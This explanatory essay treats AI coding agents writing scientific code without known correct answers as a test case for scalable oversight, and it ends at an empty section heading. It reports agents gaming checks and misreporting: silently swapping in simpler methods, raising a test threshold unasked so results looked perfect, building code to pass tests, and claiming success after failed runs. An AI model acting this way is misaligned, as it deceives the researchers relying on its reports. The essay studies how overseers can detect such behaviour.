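# Scientific code without ground truth as a test case for scalable oversight

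## What are the oracle problem and scalable oversight?

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a metal rod cools when its conductivity changes with temperature, a problem that no textbook formula solves. The researcher asks a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human input) to solve the equation using the Crank–Nicolson method, a standard way of stepping such an equation forward in time. The agent returns a program that runs without errors and a plot with a smooth curve that shows the hot end cooling. The agent may have used Crank–Nicolson, or it may have used backward Euler, a simpler scheme that can produce a curve of much the same shape with somewhat different numbers. The researcher can't tell which from the plot and has no table of correct temperatures to check it against.

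According to *Inference after coding agents* (2026), empirical scientists now delegate large parts of their data analysis and modelling to coding agents. They typically supply the data and a description of the question, and get executable code back. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe how users who once made each decision themselves now oversee a run in which the agent makes the decisions, while remaining responsible for the result.

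Two fields have studied problems like the researcher's. In software testing, the oracle problem is the difficulty of testing programs whose output cannot be checked, and testers have written about it since at least the early 1980s. In AI safety, scalable oversight is the problem of how a person can supervise an AI system whose work they cannot reliably judge.

### Programs without an oracle

An oracle is any procedure that decides whether a program's output is correct for a given input. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, give the example of a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. The function returns "false" for 1900. To mark that as correct, the oracle needs the rule that century years are not leap years unless they are divisible by 400. The rule may come from a written specification, a person or another program, and Mughal and Bilal argue that this source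 limits how far anyone should trust the oracle's verdict. If a coding agent writes a program and its tests from the same understanding of the task, the tests can pass even when both are wrong.

Oracles also make mistakes. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes these mistakes with two terms from decision theory. A miss occurs when the tester believes the program passed although it did something wrong, and a false alarm occurs when the tester believes it failed although it behaved properly. A check's miss rate is the share of faulty work that it accepts, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound work that it rejects. A check that rejects everything has a miss rate of zero, so both rates are needed to judge a check.

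The oracle problem arises when there is no oracle, meaning no way to tell whether a program's output is correct, or when using one is impractical. Elaine Weyuker gave the classic account in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982). Much work on testing assumed that someone could always tell whether an output was right, and Weyuker argued that this is unrealistic for many programs. She called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if the tester would need an extraordinary amount of time to work out whether the output is correct.

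Some programs are non-testable because people write them to find an answer that nobody knows yet. Others produce too much output to check in full, even if any single number could be checked in an afternoon. In Weyuker's remaining class, the tester is mistaken about what the program should do and so compares the output with the wrong specification. This tester doesn't notice the lack of a correct oracle, because they already have an oracle, but it will pass faulty output and fail sound output.

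The correct output of simulation code is unknown almost by definition. *Challenges for Verifying and Validating Scientific Software in Computational Materials Science* (2019) describes a researcher who may run a new code on familiar materials or an established code on unknown ones. The researcher can compare results for familiar materials with their known properties, but the paper argues that nobody can define a precise oracle for software that explores new ideas and methods. Statistical code has the same problem, since an analyst estimates a drug's effect from a sample because nobody knows the true effect, and so cannot check the estimate against it.

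The volume of output also makes checking hard. A fluid simulation can produce values at millions of grid points over thousands of time steps, and the only full check may be to repeat the whole computation by other means. Scientists' expectations are an unreliable check because some are wrong, and correcting them is a good part of why scientists run the computation. A researcher who expects a peak and gets one may stop looking for errors. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a systematic review, found that 30% of the studies it covered reported oracle problems as an obstacle to testing. The share of programs that have these problems could be quite different.

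The researcher with the cooling rod has no reference implementation, meaning an existing, trusted program to compare new code against. The difficulty shrinks a great deal when one exists. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, collects eight projects in which scientists and developers used coding agents, mostly in computational biology. One group had agents rewrite STAR, a widely used program that matches fragments of RNA to a genome. The group ran both versions on the same 10,000 fragments of yeast RNA and measured more than 99.8% agreement. Across the eight projects, agents did best where people had such an external standard. In some cases, comparison with a reference exposed inappropriate simplifications that agents had made while working alone, and contributors learned not to treat an agent's own report of success as reliable evidence.

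Without a full reference, testers can still use partial checks. One is a pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently for the same task. Another is a metamorphic relation, a known relation between the outputs for related inputs. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives the example that negating a number must leave its square unchanged.

### Supervisors who know less than the system

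Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions that differ in emphasis. The older one, from 2016, defines the problem as how to use a limited amount of human oversight effectively when training AI models. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as how to supervise systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires.

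The 2016 definition concerns work that a person could judge with enough time, but there isn't enough time to judge all of it. The 2022 definition concerns work that a person lacks the ability to judge, and more time might not help. Weyuker's list has a rough counterpart to each, since it includes output that is too voluminous to check and output with no known right answer. The match is rough because the right answer can be unknown even to someone with the relevant skill, just as an expert in heat flow doesn't know the rod's temperatures in advance.

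A weak supervisor is a person or model that must judge work beyond its ability or knowledge. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) similarly describes AI systems whose capabilities may exceed those of a human "or otherwise weak" evaluator. The definition includes models because experimenters often use a small model in place of the person. Weakness is relative to the task, so a distinguished physicist who has never studied numerical integration is a weak supervisor of a program that performs it.

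Researchers have proposed aids for such supervisors. In debate, an AI system argues both sides of a question before a human judge, who decides based on the strength of the arguments. Other proposals split a hard evaluation into smaller ones that a person can manage. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cited progress in limited settings but found no documented case of a leading AI company using these protocols in production. It also found no literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI-written code and experiments.

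These aids are hard to test because if the supervisor can't tell good work from bad, it is unclear how the experimenter can tell whether the supervisor succeeded. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed addressing this with a method called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another, then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements.

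Bowman and colleagues turned this into an experimental design. The non-experts understand the task but lack some knowledge or skill that it requires. They work with a model that has most of what they lack but does not reliably apply it as they want. They may question the model, compare its answers and use any other technique they can think of, but they may not use help from experts, including anything experts have already written. In an example from Cotra, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or opening a medical journal.

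The non-experts stop when they are convinced that the model is performing well. The experts come in only after that, to grade how well the non-experts did. The researchers then revise the technique and repeat the cycle, aiming for one that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, with no expert to catch their mistakes. In software testing terms, a sandwiching experiment has an oracle but withholds it from the participants. Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with multiple-choice questions, using an answer key as the oracle instead of experts.

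### Judging the outcome and judging the process

A supervisor who can't tell whether an answer is right may still be able to tell whether the method is sound. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) uses grade-school arithmetic to compare outcome-based feedback, which depends only on the final result, with process-based feedback, which covers each step of reasoning. A model trained on whether its final answers were correct got 23.5% of them wrong, nearly the same as the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate solutions written by people.

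Human raters then checked the steps of solutions that had reached the correct answer. They found at least one mistake in 19.8% of those from the model that learned from answers, compared with 11.4% of those from the model that learned by imitation. The raters disagreed a lot, so the size of that gap is uncertain. But checking only the final answers would have caught none of these mistakes.

Uesato and colleagues had a complete and easy-to-use oracle for the outcome, because every problem in their set has a known whole number as its answer. Without such an oracle, process is most of what remains to judge. This is a large part of the argument in *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, an organisation that builds AI tools for research. Anyone who can't judge something by how well it worked has to ask whether it was structurally the right thing to do. In one of Ought's examples, archaeologists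 can't expect ever to learn the true dates of the earliest stone tools, but they trust their estimates because they can reason about the age of the sediment the tools lie in.

The meaning of some scientific results depends on how they were produced. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect, and it keeps that meaning only if the analyst did not choose the analysis after seeing which one gave a favourable number. Two identical p-values can therefore differ in validity, and a reader cannot tell this from the numbers alone. *Inference after coding agents* describes a way to correct p-values produced by agents. The method reruns the agent's code on subsamples of the data, estimates how much the choice of analysis depended on the results, and adjusts the p-value accordingly.

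Outcome checks can also affect what an agent builds. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes coding agents that had access to the tests while working on a software library. They passed by writing the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing, so the user did not have a working library.

Checking the process can still be hard for a weak supervisor. As Uesato and colleagues note, people need to understand a task to pick out good steps. A researcher who can't follow the code of a heat-flow solver may be no better able to judge the code than the curve it produces.

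### What counts as method substitution

Method substitution means using a different, usually simpler, method from the one the user asked for, without saying so. If the agent in the opening example ran backward Euler and presented the curve without comment, it substituted a method.

The definition applies only if the user named a method. If the request leaves the method open, the agent fills a gap in the instructions by choosing one. Sun and colleagues separate the two cases in a benchmark for systems that monitor coding agents. In one part, they delete requirements from a task document, so that the code contains behaviour the document never mentions. In another, SilentSwap, they leave the document alone and alter the code until it departs from what the document describes. They accept an alteration only if the existing tests pass before and after it, while a new test for the altered behaviour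 passes before it and fails after. In one example, the altered program scores answers by similarity of meaning instead of exact match. It still prints a score, but the score measures something else. SilentSwap is evidence that a substitution can get past a test suite, but because the researchers planted the swaps, it is not evidence of how often agents make them.

*Challenges for Verifying and Validating Scientific Software in Computational Materials Science* describes an ordinary bug as "a faulty implementation of a valid theoretical method". The rod program has such a bug if it attempts Crank–Nicolson and gets a sign wrong. If it correctly implements backward Euler instead, it has no bug in this sense, and a search for coding errors will find nothing. The temperatures may even be good enough for the purpose, but the researcher will report Crank–Nicolson in the paper and rely on accuracy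 properties of a method the program didn't use.

If the agent reports a change, however, the user can object to it. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis*, Inguglia (2026) gave two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, the same written instructions for finding signals from merging black holes in simulated detector data. Inguglia uses "silent deviation" for a change to the specified procedure that the operator does not see, and "explicit self-correction" for a change that the agent reports before applying it. Both agents ran into three mismatches between the instructions and the computer they were using, including a command option that did not exist and data files numbered from 0 instead of 1. Codex reported all three, while Claude Code fixed them without saying so. These silent fixes would be hard to call method substitution, because Claude Code still used the method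 Inguglia had asked for.

In a second run, Inguglia asked for test signals with strengths between 7 and 50, in a search that counts a signal as detected only above 8. Codex kept to the stated range and missed one signal in a hundred. Claude Code raised the lower limit to 8 without saying so, which guaranteed a perfect detection rate. Inguglia blames neither agent and attributes the difference to how each read an instruction that left the threshold's role implicit. Claude Code also changed a parameter more than a method. Still, the user got an easier test than the one requested, without being told, and the result looked, if anything, better.

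Inguglia uses "auditability" to mean how far an operator can reconstruct what an agent did, and why, from its logs and its report on itself. A substitution may be clearly visible in the run record (the log of an agent's commands, code changes, intermediate results and messages) but missing from the summary that the researcher actually reads.

Deception also requires intent. Bowman and colleagues distinguish models that have knowledge their supervisors lack from models that are "acting intentionally to mislead us". Method substitution can happen with or without such intent. An agent might find that the requested solver fails to converge, use a simpler one to finish the job, and leave the change out of a short summary. The researcher would then hold the same false belief as if the agent had meant to mislead them. Intent is also hard to establish from outside, whereas a competent reader of the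 code can tell whether it implements Crank–Nicolson.

Are people like the researcher with the rod weak supervisors in the sense used in oversight research, or do they only lack an answer key that any expert would also lack? If they are weak supervisors, what should happen when an agent substitutes a method? Who would notice, how often, and by looking at what?

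## How does a substituted method give a plausible result, and how often does it happen?

A simpler method usually estimates the same quantity as the method it replaces, so the two results tend to be close. In a simplified version of the cooling rod, with constant conductivity, the temperature difference along the rod decays exponentially. Suppose ten equal time steps cover the time it takes the difference to fall to 36.8% of its starting value. After those ten steps, Crank–Nicolson gives 36.8%, correct to three figures, and backward Euler gives 38.6%. Both curves fall smoothly, and a researcher who sees only the backward Euler curve has no reason to suspect that 38.6% is too high.

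### A constant in place of an adaptive rule

Something similar happened in a rewrite of bayesm, one of the eight projects that Li and colleagues collected. Bayesm is a statistics package, written largely in R, that marketing researchers use to model how people choose between products. Its methods are Bayesian, which means the analyst starts with a probability distribution for an unknown quantity, called the prior, and updates it with data to get a new distribution, called the posterior. Most of these models have no formula for the posterior, so the package uses a sampler, an algorithm that produces thousands of random draws from it.

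Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 translated the package into Rust, a faster language, with little guidance beyond repeated prompts to continue. Because the draws are random, the old and new programs never give identical numbers, so the researchers compared averages. The basic translation passed this test, which allowed each average to differ from the original's by at most 0.25 posterior standard deviations.

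The agents then added HART, a method from a separate R package. Standard bayesm assumes that people's preferences depend linearly on their characteristics, whereas HART uses decision trees, which can capture more complicated patterns. Trees also fit noise easily, so HART shrinks their effects towards zero. The original bases this shrinkage on the model's current estimate of how widely the coefficients vary, so each coefficient gets shrinkage suited to its scale. The agents' version used the same fixed constant for every coefficient.

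Suppose the real effects are around 0.1 for one coefficient and around 10 for another. A constant suited to effects of about 1 will suppress too little noise in the first coefficient and flatten real differences in the second.

Li and colleagues compared the two versions on the original package's example, which has 946 bank customers and 14 coefficients. The two versions' predictions had a correlation of 0.991. The new version also reproduced most of the main difference between customer groups, giving 1.91 where the original gave 2.10 and a straight-line model gave 0.11. But 11 of the 14 coefficients fell outside the tolerance for averages, and the coefficient at the centre of the example was off by 1.20 standard deviations.

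Those results are compatible because correlation measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If every prediction in the new version were half the original prediction plus three, the correlation would be exactly 1. This correlation also pools more than 13,000 predictions, one for each combination of customer and coefficient. If some coefficients are much larger than others on average, that alone can raise the correlation, even if the predictions for any one coefficient match poorly.

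The researchers confirmed the cause by changing the constant. As they loosened it, the share of variation between customers that the model explained rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, passing the original's 21.4%. So a user could have tuned the constant to match the original's figure and still had the wrong method, since no single constant suits every coefficient. Adding more trees did not help either.

Li and colleagues call the fault a "design error" and describe no attempt to conceal it. They don't say whether the agents mentioned the constant when delivering the code. The case is therefore good evidence that a simpler method can pass for the requested one, but it isn't evidence that an agent hid a change. The researchers could measure the gap because they had the original HART for comparison. Without it, they would have had a model that separated customer groups far better than a straight line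 did, and they would probably have been satisfied with it.

### Two faults that comparisons of averages missed

The agents made two more mistakes in the same project. Both were ordinary bugs in the method they had been asked to implement, and they show how a wrong program can pass a reasonable check.

Both were in a new sampler that used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which explores the posterior in steps guided by its slope. The sampler needs a rough estimate of the posterior's width for each parameter, so it can take large steps where the posterior is wide and small steps where it is narrow. One function returned one divided by each parameter's variance (the square of its standard deviation) when it should have returned the variance itself.

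On a model of product choice, this did no visible harm. All the parameters had posteriors of about the same width, so every estimate was wrong by about the same factor. The sampler's automatic tuning of its overall step size corrected for this. The averages agreed with those from the older sampler to within 0.1 standard deviations.

The bug showed up on a model of count data, in which one parameter's posterior was about nine times as wide as the others. The variances should have been in a ratio of roughly 81 to 1, but the function returned 1 to 81. The widest parameter therefore got the smallest steps and barely moved during the run, while the narrow ones jumped across their ranges. The run failed standard convergence checks. If the researchers had tested only the product-choice model, they would have seen no sign of the problem.

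The other bug affected a variant of the sampler that automatically sets the length of the path it travels before recording a draw. The variant built these paths incorrectly, which biased a covariance parameter in the product-choice model. Covariance describes how much people's preferences vary and how they vary together. The researchers had compared only average preferences, which can match even when the spreads are quite different. They found the bias with a check called simulation-based calibration.

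### How simulation-based calibration exposed the bias

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, designed the check for models whose correct posterior nobody knows. An obvious alternative is to pick a true value, simulate data from it and see whether the program recovers it. But a single trial can mislead. The simulated data may happen to be unusual, so that a correct program misses the true value, while a faulty program with a far too wide posterior covers it. Simulation-based calibration uses many trials and looks at the pattern across them:

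1. Draw a parameter value at random from the prior. This is the true value for the trial.
2. Use the model to simulate a dataset from that value.
3. Run the sampler on the dataset and collect some draws from the posterior, say nine.
4. Count how many of the nine draws fall below the true value. The count, from 0 to 9, is the true value's rank.
5. Repeat this many times, say 1,000, and plot how often each rank occurs.

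If the sampler is correct, every rank is equally likely. Steps 1 and 2 produce a true value θ and simulated data y with probability p(θ)p(y|θ), which equals p(y)p(θ|y) by Bayes' rule. So for any given dataset, the true value is a random draw from the posterior. A correct sampler's nine draws come from the same distribution, so the true value is as likely to come first as fifth or last. In 1,000 trials, each rank should turn up about 100 times, and the counts will usually fall between about 75 and 125.

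Nobody needs to know the correct posterior. The shape of the plot also hints at the fault. If the sampler's draws are too low, the true value tends to rank high, and the plot slopes up to the right. If they are too high, it slopes down. A posterior that is too wide produces a hump, because the true value ranks near the middle too often, and one that is too narrow produces a U.

In the bayesm project, the plot for the covariance parameter was tilted, which pointed to a systematic bias. After the agents' path-building code was corrected, the ranks were consistent with a flat plot. Li and colleagues then ran the check on all the corrected samplers, with 500 to 1,000 trials for each model, and found no further departures from flatness.

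The check can miss a substituted method. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that it compares two pieces of code, one that simulates the data and one that analyses them. It passes if both contain the same model and the sampler works properly. HART with a fixed constant is a coherent model, but not the one the user requested. If an agent wrote the simulator with the same fixed constant, the ranks could come out flat. To catch the substitution, someone would have to write the simulator from the original rule.

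The usual version of the check can also miss a program that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior. The true value came from the prior too, so the ranks are again flat. Modrák and colleagues fix this by also ranking a quantity that depends on the data, such as the likelihood, which measures how well a parameter value accounts for the dataset.

### How often it happens

The eight projects can't give a rate, because their contributors were not a representative sample of people who use coding agents. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides counts from an experiment in which agents reproduced 30 well-known methods from 12 areas of machine learning. For each run, a written contract listed the method, the datasets, the comparisons to make and the results to expect. In 17 of the 30 runs, the researchers found at least one "methodological hallucination", which they define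 as a silent departure from the contract that leaves the program running.

| Category | Runs (of 30) | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Method integrity collapse | 5 | The core method is missing or replaced, or a key comparison never ran |
| Silent protocol degradation | 6 | The agent changed the training or test set-up without permission |
| Scale-driven conclusion inversion | 4 | A small-scale run reversed the original finding |
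| Quantitative key mismatch | 2 | Results appeared under names that the checking program did not expect |
| Incomplete execution | 16 | Some required experiments never finished |

The categories overlap, so one run can count in several rows. Two of them have little to do with substitution. One covers unfinished experiments, and the other covers minor naming errors, such as filing a result under "acc" when the checker requires "accuracy".

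The clearest example of a replaced method involves retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents and a language model, the generator, writes an answer from them. Yu and colleagues report in their main text that the generator failed to compile and the agent replaced it with a lookup for exactly matching strings. The lookup matched the expected scores without any training. Such a score is little evidence of how the real system would handle a question whose answer isn't already stored.

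The appendix to the same paper gives a different account of this run. It says the generator was working but answered from what it had memorised in training whenever retrieval failed. In those cases, 1.8% of its answers were exactly right, compared with 42.1% when retrieval succeeded. By this account, the experiment was flawed but used a working generator rather than a string lookup, so the example should carry less weight than its place in the main text suggests.

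It would also be too strong to say that five agents replaced the core method. In the other four runs in that category:

- one agent tested the language model BERT on tasks of its own choosing, such as sentiment analysis, when the paper called for others
- two agents never ran the comparison on which the paper's claim depended
- one method trained unstably and did not show its expected advantage.

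Three runs in the "silent protocol degradation" row are closer to method substitution. One agent trained ColBERT, a document-search model, without the deliberately confusing wrong answers that its training relies on. Two others trained models from scratch when the method required a model already trained on a large dataset. Adding the retrieval run gives about four substitutions in 30, though another reader could reasonably count differently.

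With so few runs, the rate is very uncertain. Five in 30 is 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 34%. For four in 30, the interval is about 5% to 30%. These intervals account only for chance, and the figure may not carry over to scientific code in general. All 30 methods come from machine learning, and the one contract that Yu and colleagues print in full calls for a reduced-scale reproduction on a laptop graphics card with 8 GB of memory. A researcher with a computing cluster would face fewer obstacles.

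Other features of the study could make its count too low. All 30 runs used the researchers' auditing framework, which is meant to prevent shortcuts. The researchers also tested Claude Code without the framework and report that it frequently removed parts of a neural network or lowered the resolution of images, but they give no count. A run was "clean" if it passed the framework's checks, so a run with a substitution that the checks missed would count as one of the 13 clean runs.

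### Right answers with wrong explanations

An agent can also get a good-looking result and be wrong about why it works. *Position* (2026) calls this "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism". It describes 28 runs in which coding agents tried to tell muons from electrons in simulated data, using the times at which their light reaches a detector buried in ice. The experimenter already knew a good measure, the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first. This share is higher for muons because their light arrives with a sharper front.

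Three agents invented a similar-sounding measure, the share of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's duration. This share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons when the particle passed 10 metres from the detector. The agents concluded from this difference that electrons have the sharper front.

The agents had the comparison backwards. Electron events at that distance contained about eight times as many photons as muon events, so they were more likely to include a few very late ones. Those late photons lengthened the event, so most of its light fell in the first quarter of its duration. With a fixed window of one nanosecond, the same data gave 37% for muons and 17% for electrons. At 25 metres, where the two kinds of event had similar numbers of photons, the agents' measure no longer separated them.

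A right-looking result with a wrong explanation appeared in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two Gemini models. The conference abstract of *Position* gives the Gemini figure as 4 of 8, but the full paper classes the extra run as an ordinary failure because the agent's data contradicted its headline result. One person classified all the runs, and *Position* claims only that the pattern exists, not how often it occurs.

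The agents in these seven runs were free to choose their measure, so none of the runs is a case of method substitution. But they show the same weakness in checking by results, which is that a stand-in can track the right quantity under the conditions someone happened to test and fail under others.

In seven further runs of the same experiment, the prompt gave the agents the formula for the good measure. All five Claude agents applied it correctly, and both Gemini agents based their answers on it too. So agents don't always swap the method, at least when it is fully specified, takes little compute and is only a few lines long. But seven runs are too few to show that substitution is rare even under those conditions. If agents did it 30% of the time, seven runs without a substitution would still happen about 8% of the time.

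### What prompts a substitution

Many of the departures that Yu and colleagues found followed a practical obstacle. An agent reproducing PEGASUS, a model that summarises text, could not download the trained model it needed, so it trained one from scratch. In another run, all nine attempts to use a set of simulated robots crashed. The agent still claimed success at this kind of control in its report, based on a much simpler pole-balancing task.

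Limited computing power has a similar effect. Suppose a program runs out of memory while processing images of 256 by 256 pixels. The agent can process fewer images at a time, which leaves the experiment essentially unchanged, or it can shrink the images to 64 by 64, which changes the experiment. Either fix removes the error, and an agent that is trying to get the program to run has no reason to prefer the first.

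The run-by-run results fit this explanation. Of the 16 runs that did not finish, 10 also had a method or protocol failure, compared with only one of the other 14. Part of this link comes from how the categories are defined, because a comparison that never ran can count both as a method failure and as an unfinished experiment. No one gave agents the same task with and without an obstacle, which would be a much better test of the cause.

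Some substitutions happen because the method is hard to implement, even when no file is missing and there is enough memory. In a data-compression project described by Li and colleagues, the agent repeatedly wrote incorrect, simplified versions and tests that those versions passed. The developer caught them only by reading the code. The HART rule was hard because the agents could not determine from the numbers alone how the original set its shrinkage, although they could compare their numbers with the original's.

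The user's goal can also favour a simpler method. In another of the projects, a researcher asked GPT-5.5 to speed up hifiasm without reducing quality. Hifiasm assembles genomes from long DNA sequences, correcting errors in the sequences over several rounds. The model's early proposals included cutting the number of rounds and fixing the size of data structures to suit the small development dataset. Fewer rounds would save time and still produce an assembled genome, but possibly a worse one. Fixed sizes might work well until someone loaded a larger dataset.

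The researcher could see and reject these proposals, so they don't count as silent substitution. More detailed instructions stopped them. The version the researcher eventually chose was 25.1% faster on simulated data held back for testing and 14.7% faster on real human data, with almost identical output.

In a project that inserted artificial mutations into DNA data, agents also tended to skip difficult cases, such as overlapping edits, unless the specification covered them. The resulting genomes looked plausible but were wrong. In response, the team made the program stop with an error whenever it could not make an edit safely.

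## What can tests on the output show when the right answer is unknown?

A user who doesn't know the correct output can still run a program several times and check whether the outputs are consistent with each other. Simulation-based calibration does this with hundreds of runs or more. Other tests need only two or three runs and some subtraction, and one of them can reveal that the program uses a different method from the intended one.

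### Halving the step

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to solve the exponential decay equation y′ = −y from t = 0 to t = 1, starting at y = 1, with the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method. This method moves forward in small steps and combines four estimates of the slope in each one. Without telling the user, the agent instead uses Euler's method, which computes the slope once, at the start of each step, and follows it in a straight line.

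With a step of length h, Euler's method multiplies y by 1 − h each time, so ten steps of 0.1 give 0.9¹⁰ = 0.34868. The user halves the step twice and looks at how much the answer changes.

| Step | Euler | Change | Fourth-order Runge–Kutta | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34868 | | 0.3678797744 | |
| 0.05 | 0.35849 | 0.00981 | 0.3678794611 | 0.0000003133 |
| 0.025 | 0.36323 | 0.00474 | 0.3678794424 | 0.0000000187 |

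With Euler's method, the second change is about half the first. With Runge–Kutta, it is about a seventeenth, and the ratio of the first change to the second approaches 16 as the steps get smaller.

These ratios come from each method's order. A method has order p if, for a small step h, its error at a fixed time is roughly C·hᵖ for some constant C. The output is then about Y + C·hᵖ, where Y is the unknown right answer. Subtracting the output for step h/2 from the output for step h cancels Y and leaves C·hᵖ(1 − 2⁻ᵖ). The next difference has the same form with h/2 in place of h, so it is 2ᵖ times smaller. A ratio of 2 therefore means order one, and 16 means order four.

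The user doesn't need the exact answer (1/e, or 0.36788) but does need to know that the requested method should give a ratio near 16. Someone who knows only that results should converge as the steps shrink will see them converge and will probably take that as confirmation.

The error here is too small to see on a plot. With a step of 0.001, Euler's method ends at 0.36770, which is 0.05% too low. On a plot 1,000 pixels high with an axis from 0 to 1, the Euler curve is never more than a fifth of a pixel from the true one.

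The same test works on the simplified cooling rod. If the user runs the code with 10, 20 and then 40 time steps on the same spatial grid, the second change in the result is smaller than the first by a factor of about 4 under Crank–Nicolson, which is second-order, and about 1.9 under backward Euler, which is first-order.

A correct program can also fail the test. The formula for the error assumes a smooth solution and fairly small steps. If a heater switches on partway through a step, a correct Runge–Kutta program may show a much lower order. With extremely small steps, rounding errors become much larger than the differences, and the ratio becomes meaningless.

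It also identifies only the order of a method. Many fourth-order methods exist, and an agent that used a different one would pass.

### Inventing a problem with a known answer

The original rod, whose conductivity changes with temperature, has no textbook formula to compare against. A tester can get around this by choosing the answer first and building a problem to fit it, which is called the method of manufactured solutions:

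1. Choose a smooth formula for the temperature, such as u = e⁻ᵗ sin(πx), where x is the position along the rod.
2. Substitute it into the heat equation. The two sides won't balance, so work out what is left over.
3. Add the leftover to the program as an extra source of heat. The chosen formula is now the exact solution of the modified problem.
4. Run the program with finer and finer steps, and check that its error shrinks at the rate the requested method should have.

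The formula doesn't have to describe a real rod, but it should exercise every term of the equation. A formula that gives the rod the same temperature everywhere would never test the code for changing conductivity.

Salari and Knupp report in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000) that the procedure can find any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. Replacing Crank–Nicolson with backward Euler is one such mistake, because halving the time step then halves the error instead of quartering it. The procedure can miss mistakes that don't change the order, and they give examples from blind tests.

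The expected convergence rate has to come from the request. *Development of Anisotropic Magnetized Viscosity for Magnetized Liner Inertial Fusion Simulations* (2026) describes a fusion code that deliberately uses backward Euler, so its developers expect first-order convergence in time and second-order in space. They want to see the error halve when the time step is halved, but for the researcher with the rod, the same result is evidence that the code uses a different method from the one requested.

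People already run these tests on large collections of code. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) describes an audit that combined step refinement with manufactured solutions to test a bank of equation solvers intended as training material for a language model. The audit found a convergence order of 2.00 on smooth problems for a solver that models fluid seeping through a porous material.

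Manufactured solutions can also catch a program that solves the wrong equation. If the tester works out the leftover from the intended equation and the program has dropped a term, the error will stop shrinking at some point, however fine the steps are. As with simulation-based calibration, the test misses the mistake if the agent derives both the leftover and the program from the same wrong equation.

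Step-halving alone offers no such protection. A program with the wrong equation can converge to the wrong answer at exactly the right rate.

AI-written simulations often solve the wrong equations. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models 220 tasks for MOOSE, a widely used simulation platform, and let them use error messages to repair their work. For each of the three main models, 39–40% of all cases still ran but differed substantially from an expert's version in their equations, boundary conditions or other physics. A simulation counted as running even if it hit an error after it started solving, so some of these cases might have failed visibly later.

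### Relations, conservation laws and limiting cases

Metamorphic relations check output against knowledge of the problem instead of a known answer. Terragni traces the idea to a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu. Its main attraction is that it saves effort, because a tester writes the relation once and can then apply it to any number of randomly generated inputs.

In the decay example, doubling the starting value should double the final one. Euler's method passes this test perfectly, because it multiplies any starting value by the same number. Almost any method an agent might use in its place would also pass.

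A better relation for this purpose is that running time forwards and then backwards should return y to its starting value of 1. With steps of 0.1, Runge–Kutta returns y to 1.0000001, while Euler's method returns it to 0.904, so a tester can detect the substitution without knowing the exact answer. But with steps of 0.001, Euler's method returns y to 0.999, and a tester who accepts anything within 1% will miss the substitution.

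Conservation checks have the same weakness. The total heat in an insulated rod should stay constant, but standard versions of Crank–Nicolson and backward Euler both conserve it, so the check can't distinguish them. Checking energy is more informative for a swinging pendulum. In suitable units, a small swing obeys x″ = −x, and Euler's method multiplies the energy by 1 + h² at every step. With steps of 0.01, the energy rises by 87% over ten swings, whereas with Runge–Kutta it falls by less than one part in a billion.

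If the agent had used leapfrog, a simple second-order method, the energy would have stayed nearly constant and the check would have passed, even though the pendulum could still reach the bottom of its swing at slightly the wrong time. A conservation check exposes a substitution only if the requested method conserves the quantity noticeably better than its replacement.

Limiting cases, such as the rod with constant conductivity, are special versions of a problem that have known answers. A rod that starts at the same temperature everywhere is a much weaker test, because any reasonable method will correctly leave it unchanged. Engineers have many similar checks. *FEM-Bench* (2025) lists several for structural mechanics, including whether forces balance, whether a symmetrical problem gets a symmetrical answer and whether energy is consistent.

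These checks are often better at finding gross errors than changes of method. Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, gives an example from medical scanning. The program assumed that the scanner had turned through 360 degrees when it had turned through 180. The image had doubled edges and 5,326 negative values of a quantity that can't be negative.

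Yang built a system that applies mathematical checks to AI-written simulations, and reports that it cut silent failures from 42% to 1.5% across 134 cases. The 42% appears to come from only 12 problems, which Yang also used to design the checks. A fairer comparison comes from 72 new tasks submitted by 12 outside scientists, where the success rate was 53% without the checks and 89% with them. Some of the checks examine the plan before the program runs, so this large improvement can't be attributed entirely to tests on the output.

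The relation can also be wrong. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, had language models propose 3,475 relations for testing software libraries, and 77.3% were applicable. Terragni's group checked 937 violations in language tasks by hand and found that only about 62% were real faults. Relations in numerical work can be more reliable because many are theorems, but the tester still has to pick a theorem that applies and decide how much numerical error to allow.

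### A second program for the same task

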